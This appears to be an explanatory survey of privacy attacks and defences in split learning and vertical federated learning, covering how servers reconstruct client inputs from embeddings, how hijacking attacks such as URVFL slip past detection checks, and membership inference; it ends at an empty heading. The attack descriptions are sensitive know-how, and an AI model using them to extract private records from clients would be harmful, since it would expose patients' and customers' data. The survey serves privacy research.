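# Encrypting or perturbing embeddings sent to a server in federated learning: privacy guarantees and utility costs

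## What clients send to the server, and what can go wrong

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners, the clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. In the ordinary form, a central server sends every client a copy of the model. Each client trains its copy on its own records and sends back the new parameters or the changes to them. The server merges these into one model and sends that out, and the cycle repeats until the model performs well enough. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), which describes these steps, lists benefits for data protection, since the raw records never leave the clients, but warns against assuming that the exchanged data is anonymous.

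In two overlapping forms of federated learning, split learning and vertical federated learning, the client sends something much closer to the record. It runs only the first layers of a neural network, the encoder, and sends the server their output for each record. This output is the record's embedding, which papers also call "smashed data", an "activation map" or an "intermediate representation". The server runs the remaining layers. "Server" here means both the machine and its operator, because the worry is what the operator could do with a large number of embeddings.

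### Split learning

*Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) introduced the idea of splitting a neural network between data owners with little computing power and one party with a supercomputer. The data owner keeps the layers up to a chosen point, called the cut layer, and the supercomputer takes the rest. If there are several data owners, they take turns training, and each starts with the previous owner's encoder weights.

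Split learning requires much less computation from each client than ordinary federated learning. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs, with 100 clients. Each client performed 29.4 teraflops of computation in federated learning and 0.15 in split learning, roughly 190 times less. Split learning can increase or reduce traffic, depending on the number of clients. In a second comparison, on the related CIFAR-100 set, it needed 6 GB per client against 3 GB for federated learning with 100 clients, but 1.2 GB against 2.4 GB with 500.

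Splitting the network does not by itself reduce accuracy. Running the two halves in sequence computes the same function as the whole network, and the chain rule gives the same gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights). Gupta and Raskar measured 92.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the split network and 92.45% for the same network on one machine. So if a protected version of their scheme scores lower than the unprotected one, the protection is probably the cause. A drop in accuracy is harder to attribute in later variants that let clients train in parallel. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such variants can train badly when the clients' data differ a lot, even without privacy protection.

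### Vertical federated learning

*Data Distribution in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two ways of dividing a table of data among parties. In the horizontal layout, each party holds different rows, as when several banks each have full transaction data on their own customers. Each party can train a complete model alone, and the results are combined afterwards. In the vertical layout, each party holds different columns about the same people, so the parties generally can't train complete models alone and have to work together on each record.

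A hospital and a bank in the same town might want to train a model that predicts who will fall into serious debt within a year of a hospital stay. The hospital holds diagnoses, test results and lengths of stay, while the bank holds incomes, balances and missed payments. Neither may show its columns to the other, so each runs an encoder on its own columns and sends the resulting embedding to a cloud company's server, which joins the two embeddings and computes the prediction. The bank also holds the training labels, because it knows who did fall into debt. This is split learning applied to vertical data, which Vepakomma and colleagues proposed for a radiology centre and a pathology centre with the same patients.

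Often one of the participants acts as the server, rather than a cloud company. This participant, usually called the "active party", holds the labels and runs the upper part of the model. The other participants, called "passive parties", send it their embeddings. If the bank were the active party, the hospital would send its embeddings directly to the bank.

Before computing any embeddings or starting training, the bank and the hospital must find the people they have in common. They can use private set intersection, a protocol that reveals information only about rows that match on a shared key. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* notes that training usually needs the matching rows themselves, which requires a "leaky" version of the protocol. The bank can therefore learn which of its customers have been patients at the hospital.

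### One training step

For one person, the hospital holds the columns x_H and the bank holds x_B. Their encoders are f_H and f_B, the server's layers are g, and the label is y. A step goes as follows.

1. The hospital computes its embedding z_H = f_H(x_H), and the bank computes z_B = f_B(x_B). Nothing has left either building.
2. Both send their embeddings to the server. The bank sends y as well.
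3. The server joins the embeddings, computes the prediction ŷ = g(z_H, z_B), and compares it with y. The size of the error is the loss L.
4. The server works backwards through its own layers and updates them. It arrives at two gradients, ∂L/∂z_H and ∂L/∂z_B, which give the change in the loss for a small change in each embedding. It sends each client its own.
5. The hospital multiplies ∂L/∂z_H by the derivative of z_H with respect to its encoder's weights, which gives the gradient for those weights, and updates them. The bank does the same on its side.

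In practice the parties process patients in batches, but they send a separate embedding for each patient. Training goes through the data many times, so after a hundred passes the server has received a hundred embeddings of each patient, each from a slightly different version of the encoder. The parties continue to send embeddings after training ends, because each prediction needs new ones from both parties.

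The messages are fairly large. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) calculates their sizes for ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. Each embedding has 4,096 numbers, more than the 3,072 in the original image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours). For each embedding it receives, the server returns a gradient of the same length, and a hundred passes with five clients transfer 152.6 GB in total.

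The label in step 2 is an obvious weak spot. Gupta and Raskar already described a remedy, which Vepakomma and colleagues named the U-shaped configuration. The client keeps the last layers as well as the first. The server runs only the middle ones and hands its output back, and the client computes the prediction and the loss itself. In the running case the bank would keep the last layers, since it has the labels. The server's view changes like this:

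| Point in the step | Basic split learning | U-shaped split learning |
|---|---|---|
| Client runs the encoder | Nothing | Nothing |
| Client sends its message | One embedding and one label per record | One embedding per record |
| Forward pass ends | The prediction and the loss | The output of the middle layers, which goes back to the client |
| Backward pass begins | A gradient that the server computes from the loss | A gradient that the client computes and sends |
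| Backward pass ends | The gradient for each embedding | The gradient for each embedding |
| At all times | The weights of the server's own layers | The weights of the server's own layers |

The client sends the embedding with or without the U-shape, which protects labels but not features, so the hospital gains nothing from it. Liu and colleagues add that the U-shape doubles the traffic, since activations and gradients must cross the network twice. It is still nearly essential for language models, because they learn to predict the next word. Their labels are the input text shifted by one position, so a client that sent the labels would be sending the text. Even with the U-shape, the labels are at risk because the gradient that the client sends back depends on them. A server can search for labels that would produce that gradient, which is the starting point of *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao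 and colleagues, 2026).

### Why one embedding exposes more than an averaged gradient

In ordinary federated learning, a client that trains on a batch of 64 records sends the server the average of their gradients, or the result of many such averages. Anyone trying to recover one record from that vector has to separate its contribution from those of the other 63. A client that sends embeddings gives the server 64 vectors, each of which depends on only one record and the encoder's weights, so no separation is needed.

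Miao and colleagues describe the gradients at the cut as a block of numbers that also has a separate slot for each record. Records affect each other's slots only through a common scaling factor, which the server knows and which comes from averaging the loss over the batch. An attacker can therefore work on one record at a time.

*A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives further reasons why the vertical setting is more exposed. The parties exchange messages at every iteration and every prediction, so an attacker has more to collect. Because the parties have matched their records, an insider also knows whom each embedding describes. The hospital's and the bank's embeddings describe the same person, so together they may reveal connections that neither would alone.

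The difference is one of degree, because averaged gradients also leak information, and with a batch of one the gradient isn't averaged. Miao and colleagues note that the server in split learning has access to gradients only at the cut, while a server in ordinary federated learning has them for every weight in the model. The split learning server also lacks the exact weights of the client's layers. Some variants lose part of this privacy advantage. In split federated learning, clients regularly send their encoders to a second server for averaging, so if one company runs both servers, it has the encoders as well as the embeddings.

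Gupta and Raskar thought that hiding the encoder would be enough protection, though they said that a rigorous analysis was beyond their paper. They granted that a server could build a decoder if it knew the client's weights, but argued that searching for those weights would take too long. A fully connected layer with N outputs has at least N! equivalent orderings, and with 4,096 outputs, testing one ordering a second would take longer than the age of the universe. However, an attacker doesn't need to find the exact weights by blind search. The server's own layers were trained on embeddings in the client's ordering, so they already contain information about it. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) describes attacks in which the server trains a substitute for the encoder and then learns to reverse it.

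### Servers and attacks

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. Papers also call such a server semi-honest or passive, and most defences assume this kind of server. For example, a cloud company could store a hospital's embeddings and study them later, and the hospital would have no way of noticing.

A malicious server departs from the protocol, for example by sending the hospital false gradients that steer its encoder towards embeddings that reveal more about its data. Yu and colleagues observe that such an attacker usually has to keep the model working well to avoid suspicion. Either kind of attacker may also collude with another party. For instance, the server and the bank may work together against the hospital.

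Three attacks matter most here:

- Reconstruction is an attempt to recover a client's input from its embedding: the patient's test results, say, or a photograph. Work on vertical federated learning calls it feature inference.
- Membership inference is an attempt to decide whether a given record was in the training data. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where merely having taken part reveals the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues hold that the attack does not apply to vertical federated learning, because matching the records has already told the parties who is in the data. That covers the parties to the matching, and leaves open what outsiders can learn from the finished model.
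- Label inference is an attempt to recover the labels. In U-shaped split learning the attacker is the server. In vertical federated learning it is more often a passive party, and *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) deals with that case, which here would be the hospital trying to work out from its own side who fell into debt.

### Three kinds of assurance

Surveys usually sort defences by technique. Shabbir and colleagues, for example, separate secure computation, perturbation of the data and changes to the architecture. The kind of privacy guarantee a technique provides matters more to a hospital deciding whether to take part, and there are three kinds.

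Cryptographic secrecy prevents the server from reading the embedding, provided that the underlying mathematical problem is too hard to solve and that the right people hold the keys (or, where several servers share the work, that they don't pool what they hold). Differential privacy uses random noise of a known size to ensure that changing one record barely changes the probabilities of what the client or the system releases. Resistance in tests shows only that certain attacks did poorly on certain data, so its value depends on how good those attacks were.

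Encryption and differential privacy protect against different risks. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* separates input privacy, which keeps the data secret during the computation, from output privacy, which limits what the trained model reveals about the data. Encryption provides input privacy. It gives no further protection once someone decrypts the model or its predictions, and a model trained entirely under encryption can still memorise patient data. Differential privacy is the strongest known form of output privacy. If the client adds the noise before sending its message, differential privacy also limits what the server can learn from that message.

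A differential privacy guarantee covers only the data to which noise is added. Most earlier work in federated learning added noise to the gradients that the server returns or to the parameters that clients share. *BVFLMSP* (2026), which presents a system for predicting patients' survival from several kinds of medical data, argues that neither approach protects a client's features when the client sends embeddings, which carry information about those features. The guarantee also depends on a parameter, epsilon, with smaller values giving stronger protection. NIST's taxonomy notes that practitioners often choose large values to preserve accuracy, and cites the 2020 US census release, which used an epsilon of 19.61.

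Noise chosen because the reconstructed images look blurry enough is supported only by tests, the third kind of assurance, though it is easily mistaken for differential privacy, the second. Shrinking the embedding, as Cihangiroglu and colleagues do in LightSplit, also relies on tests. They say that it carries no formal guarantee, so they test it against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Many evaluations have been less careful. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five defences supported only by tests against membership inference and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by an order of magnitude. Those evaluations had used weak attacks and had not reported results for the most vulnerable records.

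## Reconstructing inputs from unprotected embeddings

Abuadbba and colleagues showed in 2020 that embeddings in split learning retain much of the raw data, according to *Oops!… They Stole it Again* (2025), a paper on attacks against split learning. Later attacks differ mostly in how much access to the encoder the server needs. A server with the encoder's weights can search directly for an input whose embedding matches the one it received. A server that can only run the encoder on inputs of its choice can use the results to learn how to map embeddings back to inputs. A server with neither kind of access has to build a substitute encoder or break the protocol by using the gradients to reshape the client's encoder.

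Nearly all the experiments use photographs, where anyone can see whether the attack worked. Text calls for different methods, because words are discrete.

### Searching for a matching input

A server can obtain the encoder's weights quite easily. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) point out in *DRAG* that many systems now use frozen, publicly available encoders, whose weights anyone can download. In Gupta and Raskar's original scheme, clients pass the encoder from one to the next, so a single dishonest client could give the weights to the server.

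With the weights of the encoder f and an embedding z, the server looks for the input x that minimises

‖f(x) − z‖² + λR(x).

The attack starts from random noise, runs it through the encoder, and measures how far the result is from the embedding z. It then adjusts the input slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats. This is ordinary network training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The second term, R, penalises implausible inputs, because many different inputs can have nearly the same embedding.

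For small tables, the server may be able to solve for the inputs without searching. Suppose the hospital's encoder were a single linear layer, z = Wx + b, that turned 20 columns into 64 numbers. A server with W and b would have 64 equations for 20 unknowns and could normally solve them exactly. If the layer also set negative outputs to zero, the server might lose about half the equations, but the remaining 32 or so would still be more than the 20 it needs.

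Real encoders have more layers, so the choice of R matters a lot. According to *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025), the first such attack on split inference (the use of a split network after training) measured implausibility by total variation, which is how much neighbouring pixels differ. *Split-U-Net* (2022), which deals with brain tumour scans, used the same penalty and another on the overall size of the pixel values. Later attacks searched only among pictures that an image generator can produce, which rules out most implausible inputs.

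Lei and colleagues reconstruct pictures from intercepted embeddings using Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, their attack estimates the finished picture, runs it through the client's encoder, and adjusts the next step to bring the resulting embedding closer to the intercepted one. They attacked two widely used image encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, at several depths down to the twelfth and last layer. Their reconstructions from the deep layers were much better than those of earlier attacks, but they tested only ten photographs from each of three collections.

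### Training a decoder

A server that can run the encoder, or query a copy of it, can reconstruct inputs without a separate search for each record. It collects inputs similar to the client's, computes their embeddings, and trains a second network, the decoder, to turn each embedding back into its input. Each reconstruction then takes a single pass through the decoder. This method requires similar data but not access to the encoder's weights.

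Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, trained decoders of this kind against ViT-B/16, an image transformer that cuts a picture into patches and keeps one vector, or token, for each patch. The structural similarity between the originals and the reconstructions averaged 0.700 over eleven split points, where 1 means identical. When the client shuffled the tokens before sending them, the average fell to 0.246.

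The decoder failed on the shuffled tokens only because it relied on their original order. The tokens still carried information about their positions. Leggio and colleagues trained another network to predict those positions and put the tokens back, which largely undid the shuffling. A poor reconstruction can therefore result from the attacker's wrong assumption rather than from a loss of information.

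### What the error figures mean

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed values. If pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an error of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.15, or 15% of the range.

Mean squared error is easy to misread. An attacker who recovered a photograph perfectly but made every pixel 0.15 too bright would also score 0.0225, though the photograph's contents would be fully visible. A useless reconstruction scores far below 1. The unrecognisable images that one failed attack produced from CIFAR-10 scored about 0.067, so the scores that matter lie below that. The error also depends on how the pixels are scaled, and using a range of −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1 doubles every difference and quadruples the error. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, another common measure, is mean squared error on a logarithmic scale and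 has the same faults.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two images in small windows. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σxy, it is

SSIM = [(2μxμy + c₁)(2σxy + c₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + c₁)(σx² + σy² + c₂)],

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The final score is the average over all windows. Unrelated images score near 0.

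SSIM often matches what people see better than mean squared error does. In *Split Learning without Local Weight Sharing to Enhance Client-side Data Privacy* (2022), the leakage among clients showed a clear pattern when measured by SSIM but not by mean squared error. SSIM can also mislead, because shifting a finely detailed picture sideways by a pixel or two can lower the score sharply, although a person would hardly notice. Both measures are averages, so a small tumour has little effect on the score for a large scan, and a good average can hide one patient whose record leaks badly.

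Lei and colleagues prefer measures that compare images by the features a trained network extracts from them. These measures match human judgement better, but they can mislead when the attacker uses an image generator, because the generator fills gaps with plausible detail and may produce a convincing face that isn't the patient's.

### Building a substitute for a hidden encoder

During training, the server normally has neither the encoder's weights nor a way to query it, and the encoder changes at every step. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) attempts reconstruction without any data similar to the private inputs. The server has only the encoder's architecture. It starts with a randomly initialised copy of the encoder and a blank input, and adjusts the two in turn until the copy's output matches the embedding. However, a wrong encoder and a wrong input can together produce the right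 embedding. On the harder networks described below, the attack produced the unrecognisable images that scored 0.067.

PCAT (Gao and Zhang, 2023) uses the server's own layers, which have adapted to the client's embeddings, along with data similar to the client's. If the server freezes these layers and trains a new encoder that feeds into them, using its own data, that encoder should learn to produce embeddings like the client's.

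Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, found that this isn't enough when the client holds many layers. The substitute performs the task well on the server's data but represents pictures differently from the client's encoder, so a decoder trained on it fails on the client's embeddings. Their attack, SDAR, adds pressure to make the two agree. The server is honest-but-curious, and after each batch it does some extra work in private:

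1. It trains the substitute encoder on its own labelled images, with its real layers frozen on top.
2. It trains a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the substitute's embeddings from the client's. The substitute receives a penalty whenever the discriminator succeeds.
3. It trains a decoder to recover the server's images from the substitute's embeddings. A second discriminator penalises the decoder if the pictures it makes from the client's embeddings look unreal.
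4. It applies the decoder to the client's embeddings.

This use of discriminators is the "adversarial regularization" of the title. In symbols, the substitute s minimises

ℓ(g(s(x′)), y′) + λ · BCE(d(s(x′)), 1),

where x′ and y′ are the server's own images and labels, g is its frozen part of the model, ℓ is the ordinary training loss, and d is the first discriminator. The last term is small when d mistakes the substitute's embeddings for the client's. The weight λ was 0.02 in basic split learning.

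In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two separate halves, one for the client and one for the server. The model was ResNet-20, which has 20 layers and nine main blocks. At split level 7, where the client holds seven blocks (15 of the 20 layers), SDAR reconstructed the client's images recognisably, with a mean squared error of 0.0212. Without the two discriminators, the error was 0.0607, close to the 0.067 of a useless reconstruction. The first discriminator accounts for most of the gain, since removing only the second raised the error to 0.0234.

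The U-shaped configuration barely helped, raising the error at level 7 to 0.0247. The server also had to train a substitute for the client's last layers, and it randomised some of its own labels so that the substitute wouldn't merely memorise the server's data. Using this substitute, the server guessed the client's labels with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 15% for PCAT and 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Accuracy was lower with more classes, at 74% for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 37% for the 200 of Tiny ImageNet.

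The attack depends less on favourable conditions than one might hope. The error was 0.0297 when the server had only a twentieth as many images as the client, and 0.0258 when it didn't know the encoder's architecture. Removing ten of the 100 classes from the server's copy of CIFAR-100 raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. The server does need labelled images, and it can't use images from classes that the client lacks. These requirements restrict the attack, though perhaps only mildly for a company that knows what task it is helping to train.

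Xu, Yang and colleagues removed the need for labels in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*. Their attack, FORA, uses only the embeddings and ignores the server's part of the model. It trains a substitute for the client's network so that the two produce similar embeddings in two ways: a discriminator can't distinguish them, and their averages match after several mathematical transformations, as measured by multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy. Neither test uses labels, so the U-shape doesn't prevent the attack. The server held 5,000 images from a different collection, with overlaps removed, and built its substitute from different components than the client's network. With the split at the second of four points, FORA still reached an SSIM of 0.830 on CIFAR-10.

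Having similar data helped the server more when the inputs were faces. At the same split point on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the SSIM was 0.476 when the server used portraits from another collection and 0.777 when it used held-out portraits from CelebA. A hospital with unusual patients or equipment might therefore gain some protection, but only until somebody publishes similar records.

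### Steering the encoder with false gradients

A malicious server can make the client's encoder imitate the server's own. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi introduced this attack, called feature-space hijacking (FSHA), in 2021. The server trains an encoder and a matching decoder on data similar to the client's, along with a discriminator that distinguishes its own embeddings from the client's. It then replaces the honest gradient with one that makes the client's embeddings harder to distinguish from the server's. The client applies this gradient as in normal training, and after enough rounds the server's decoder can reconstruct the client's inputs from their embeddings.

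For FSHA, the server must control the gradients and have data similar to the client's, but it doesn't need labels. It also doesn't need to know the client's architecture, though Zhu and colleagues note that knowing it helps. In their comparison, FSHA's reconstructed images were only slightly better than SDAR's.

Hijacking leaves traces, because the server is no longer training the model that the client asked for. Two checks exploit this:

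- SplitGuard has the client occasionally send a batch with random labels. An honest server returns gradients for that batch that differ clearly from the usual ones in size and direction. A server that ignores the labels does not.
- Gradient Scrutinizer compares the gradients for different records. In honest training, two records with the same label should receive more similar gradients than two with different labels.

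If the score stays too low, the client stops training. Cihangiroglu and colleagues conclude that, because hijacking is easy to detect, the main practical threat is reconstruction by an honest-but-curious server.

*URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) challenges that conclusion. It considers vertical federated learning with a malicious active party, which would be the bank if it ran the server itself. Adding the honest training loss to FSHA wasn't enough to get it past SplitGuard. The paper's own attack also uses the labels to avoid detection. The bank first trains an encoder and decoder on complete records, which include both its own columns and the kind the hospital holds. Its discriminator then sorts embeddings by label as well as by origin. The false gradient pushes each of the hospital's embeddings towards the bank's own embeddings for the same label, so the gradients vary with the labels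 much as honest ones do.

Yao and colleagues tested the attacks with two parties that each held half of every image. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, so the errors in the table are four times as large as they would be on the earlier scale.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Detection | Mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSHA | None | 0.0317 | 0.53 |
| FSHA | SplitGuard | 0.1765 | 0.13 |
| FSHA | Gradient Scrutinizer | 0.1312 | 0.31 |
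| URVFL | None or either check | 0.0302 | 0.59 |
| URVFL, all models trained together | None or either check | 0.0176 | 0.81 |

The checks disrupt FSHA but have no effect on URVFL. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, though, URVFL's scores started below the alarm threshold, and only the average over several rounds stayed above it. A client that acted on single scores might have stopped training, but Yao and colleagues adopted the average for Gradient Scrutinizer because single scores raised too many false alarms.

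The hospital cannot run either check as described, because both use labels and only the bank has labels in the running example. The same applies to any party that contributes only features.

Yao and colleagues also attacked tables, which are closer to what the hospital holds. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so guessing the average each time should give an error of about 1. On a credit dataset, URVFL's error was 0.42, which means it recovered more than half of the variation in the hidden columns. On a network traffic dataset, its best error was 1.33, which was lower than any rival's but apparently no better than guessing averages. Holding other columns helped the attacker. With 30% of the credit columns as the target, the error fell from 0.83 when the attacker held no columns to 0.52 when it held the other 70%. The bank's knowledge of a patient's finances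 could similarly make the hospital's columns easier to reconstruct.

Comparisons between rival attacks deserve some caution. On the same CIFAR-10 test, Yao and colleagues measured an error of 0.3067 for SDAR, or about 0.077 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is as bad as the useless images above. On Tiny ImageNet they measured the equivalent of 0.034, close to the 0.030 that Zhu and colleagues reported. The settings differ, and researchers rarely tune a competitor's attack as carefully as their own. Zhu and colleagues also had to rebuild PCAT from its published description because its code wasn't public.

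### Does a deeper split protect?

It is natural to expect that an embedding from a deeper layer reveals less, since later layers keep what matters for the prediction and can discard the rest. Earlier attacks seemed to confirm this. *CausShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for vertical federated learning, lists deep cuts among the conditions under which they gave poor reconstructions. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20:

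| Split level | Client's layers, out of 20 | SDAR error | PCAT error | UnSplit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 6 | 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

Depth makes reconstruction harder, but a better attack can cancel the added protection. SDAR at level 7 did slightly better than PCAT at level 4. Someone who had tested only PCAT would have concluded that level 7 was fairly safe.

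The size of the embeddings helps to explain why so much of the picture survives. In ResNet-20, each embedding has 8,192 numbers at levels 4 to 6 and 4,096 at level 7, while the picture has only 3,072. Every level therefore has room for the whole picture, and ordinary training doesn't force the encoder to discard it. Zhu and colleagues found that wider encoders, which produce larger embeddings, were generally easier to attack. They also found that PlainNet-20, a similar network without the shortcuts that carry information past each block, was harder to attack, with an error of 0.0350 at level 7.

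Transformers don't shrink the data. ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels, or 150,528 numbers, into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, which is the same total, and the count stays the same through every block. This fits with Lei and colleagues' success in reconstructing inputs from the deep layers of CLIP and DINOv2, though their attacker also had the weights. In *BettiSplit* (July 2026), the similarity between originals and reconstructions reaches 0.98 at some deeper split points, so leakage need not fall steadily with depth.

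FORA gives the best evidence that splitting the network deeper protects inputs. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM of its reconstructions fell from 0.926 at the first split point to 0.830, 0.622 and finally 0.030 as the split moved deeper. The last figure suggests complete failure, since it is lower than the 0.108 for UnSplit, which had failed at every depth. Yet FORA was still the best of the three attacks at that point by LPIPS, one of the measures based on a trained network's features. The reconstructions were probably poor by either measure, but SSIM alone would rank the attacks in the wrong order. FORA also assumes a server that knows very little, so a server with the encoder's weights might succeed where FORA failed, and only a bound that covers every attacker could rule that out.

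A deep split also requires more computation from the client. Zhu and colleagues extended their tests to level 9, where the client holds every convolutional layer and the server has only 650 parameters. At that level, the client does almost all the computation that split learning is supposed to move to the server, and SDAR's error was still falling when training ended.

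## Membership inference: whose presence can be hidden, and from whom

Whether a hospital can hide a patient's presence in the training data depends on who is looking:

- The server receives the embeddings and may want to know whether a record it already has is among them.
- The other parties hold different columns about some of the same people.
- An outsider can only send queries to the finished model.

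Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that most attackers in federated learning are insiders. Insiders can watch the model change over many rounds, whereas an outsider usually sees only its final outputs.

When each client holds complete records, the server has a further advantage because it always knows which client sent an embedding. *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020), the preprint that introduced feature-space hijacking, points this out. A server that finds a patient's record therefore also knows which hospital treated that patient. Finding the record may be trivial if the server has the encoder's weights and its own copy of the record. It runs the copy through the encoder and looks for the same embedding among those it received. With a frozen public encoder and no added randomness, the match is exact.

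### What the other parties already know

In vertical federated learning, the parties usually know who is in the data before training starts, because they have already matched their records. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership* that many banks and hospitals aren't allowed to disclose whose records they hold. Protecting the embeddings later can't undo that disclosure. The parties also can't prevent it by adding noise before the matching, because, as NIST explains, the records would then no longer line up.

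The protocol reveals only the matches, so the patients' features and the names of patients who don't bank there stay secret. The parties can also hide everyone's identity from a cloud server by labeling rows with meaningless numbers, but this fails if the server links an embedding to a record it knows. Outsiders learn nothing from the matching, so protecting the finished model against them still makes sense.

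Sun and colleagues also hide the overlap itself by training on everyone who appears in either party's data. Each party scrambles identifiers by raising them to secret powers modulo a large prime. The order of the powers doesn't affect the result, so a person in both datasets gets the same code from each. Each party knows the codes of its own people but can't tell which of them the other party also has. It learns only how many people are in each dataset and how many are in both. This part of the method is cryptographic and assumes honest-but-curious parties.

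The hospital must now send an embedding for every bank customer, and the bank must not be able to spot the fake ones sent for people the hospital never treated. Sun and colleagues tested this on Criteo, a dataset of about 45 million advertising records, with half of the embeddings faked. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real embedding, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the fakes were random numbers with the same average and spread as real embeddings, the AUC was 0.98. When the client instead ran a randomly chosen real record through its encoder, the AUC fell to 0.51. The bank also has to invent labels for patients who aren't its customers. Giving them all the most common label let the other side detect the fakes with an AUC of about 0.58.

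Compared with training on the real matches alone, the trained model's AUC fell by 0.08% when 5% of each party's data was synthetic, by 1.3% at 50% and by 5.1% at 95%. Training can also take much longer. If a hospital with 20,000 patients and a bank with 500,000 customers share 10,000 people, they would have to train on 510,000 records instead of 10,000.

The evidence is weaker for the fakes than for the codes, because it comes from only one detector, which looks for outliers. An embedding computed from another patient's record is nearly a duplicate rather than an outlier, so a bank that looked for duplicates might detect the fakes considerably better.

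*IDCloak* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) hides the overlap without fake records. The protocol splits the joined table into random-looking shares, which give the real values only when all parties add theirs together. It then secretly shuffles the rows and removes the unmatched ones, so no party learns which of its own people matched. This holds even if all the parties but one pool their information, provided that they follow the protocol. Chen and colleagues tested it with two to six parties and up to 253,680 records. However, the parties end up with shares instead of readable columns, so they also have to train on shares and can't simply send embeddings to a server.

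### Shadow models

Statistical attacks on membership rely mainly on overfitting. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) explains that models often have higher confidence or lower loss on their training data than on other data. According to *PQFed* (2025), the models most at risk are those that perform much better on their training data than on new data, and those trained on small datasets. The attacker may not need the true label. *Res-MIA* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks that a prediction that puts nearly all the probability on one class is itself a sign of membership.

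The attacker doesn't know in advance how large these differences are for a particular model. Shokri and colleagues solved this problem with shadow models, which are practice copies whose training data the attacker chose. An attack on embeddings works as follows:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the client's and divides it into two halves.
2. It trains a shadow network, with the same architecture as the real one, on the first half only.
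3. It runs both halves through the shadow encoder and labels each embedding "in" or "out".
4. It trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. It computes the embedding of the record in question with the client's encoder and gives it to the classifier.

The last step requires access to the client's encoder, which the server in some systems gets during normal training. *P3SL* (Fan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of split learning for small devices in which each client chooses its own split point and noise level. The clients upload their encoders every five passes through the data so that the server can average them.

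Fan and colleagues tested a shadow-model attack on VGG16-BN, an image network, with CIFAR-10 divided evenly among seven clients. The attack was right 75% to 77% of the time at all ten split points, so a deeper split made no difference to membership inference. A deeper split did make reconstruction harder in the same system, and the similarity between originals and reconstructions fell from 0.53 at the first split point to 0.37 at the tenth.

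The attack failed in two situations. When the shadow model had trained for a different number of passes than the client's model, accuracy dropped to between 48% and 51%. This mismatch gives little protection, because the server runs the training and knows how many passes the client has completed. Accuracy also fell to 50% or 51% under L2 regularisation, which added 0.08 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty discourages the large weights that a network tends to use when it memorises individual records.

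Fan and colleagues conclude that their system is robust to membership inference. But they don't report how accurately the network classified images with this penalty, which is far larger than the values around 0.0005 usual for such networks. An attack on a network that had learned almost nothing would also be 50% accurate, so the result doesn't show that the system can hide membership with little loss of classification accuracy.

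A very different test found much less leakage. In *VFLGAN* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), two parties with different columns train a generator of synthetic records. Each party runs part of a discriminator on its own data and sends the resulting embeddings to a server. To audit these embeddings, Yuan and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the whole dataset except whether it includes one particular record. They picked records that seemed especially vulnerable, trained the system 100 times with the record and 100 times without it, and collected the embeddings from each run. They then trained a classifier on 140 of these runs to tell the two cases apart and tested it on the other 60.

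Without added noise, average scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Yuan and colleagues call the risk minor, but the standard deviations were between 0.08 and 0.17, so the test could easily have missed a modest leak. When they used the same approach on the synthetic records instead of the embeddings, it scored at most 0.59 with the full set of 1,599 red wines, but 0.98 when the training set had only 100. Results on thousands of records are therefore weak evidence of privacy for a clinic with a hundred patients.

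### Why average accuracy is a weak test

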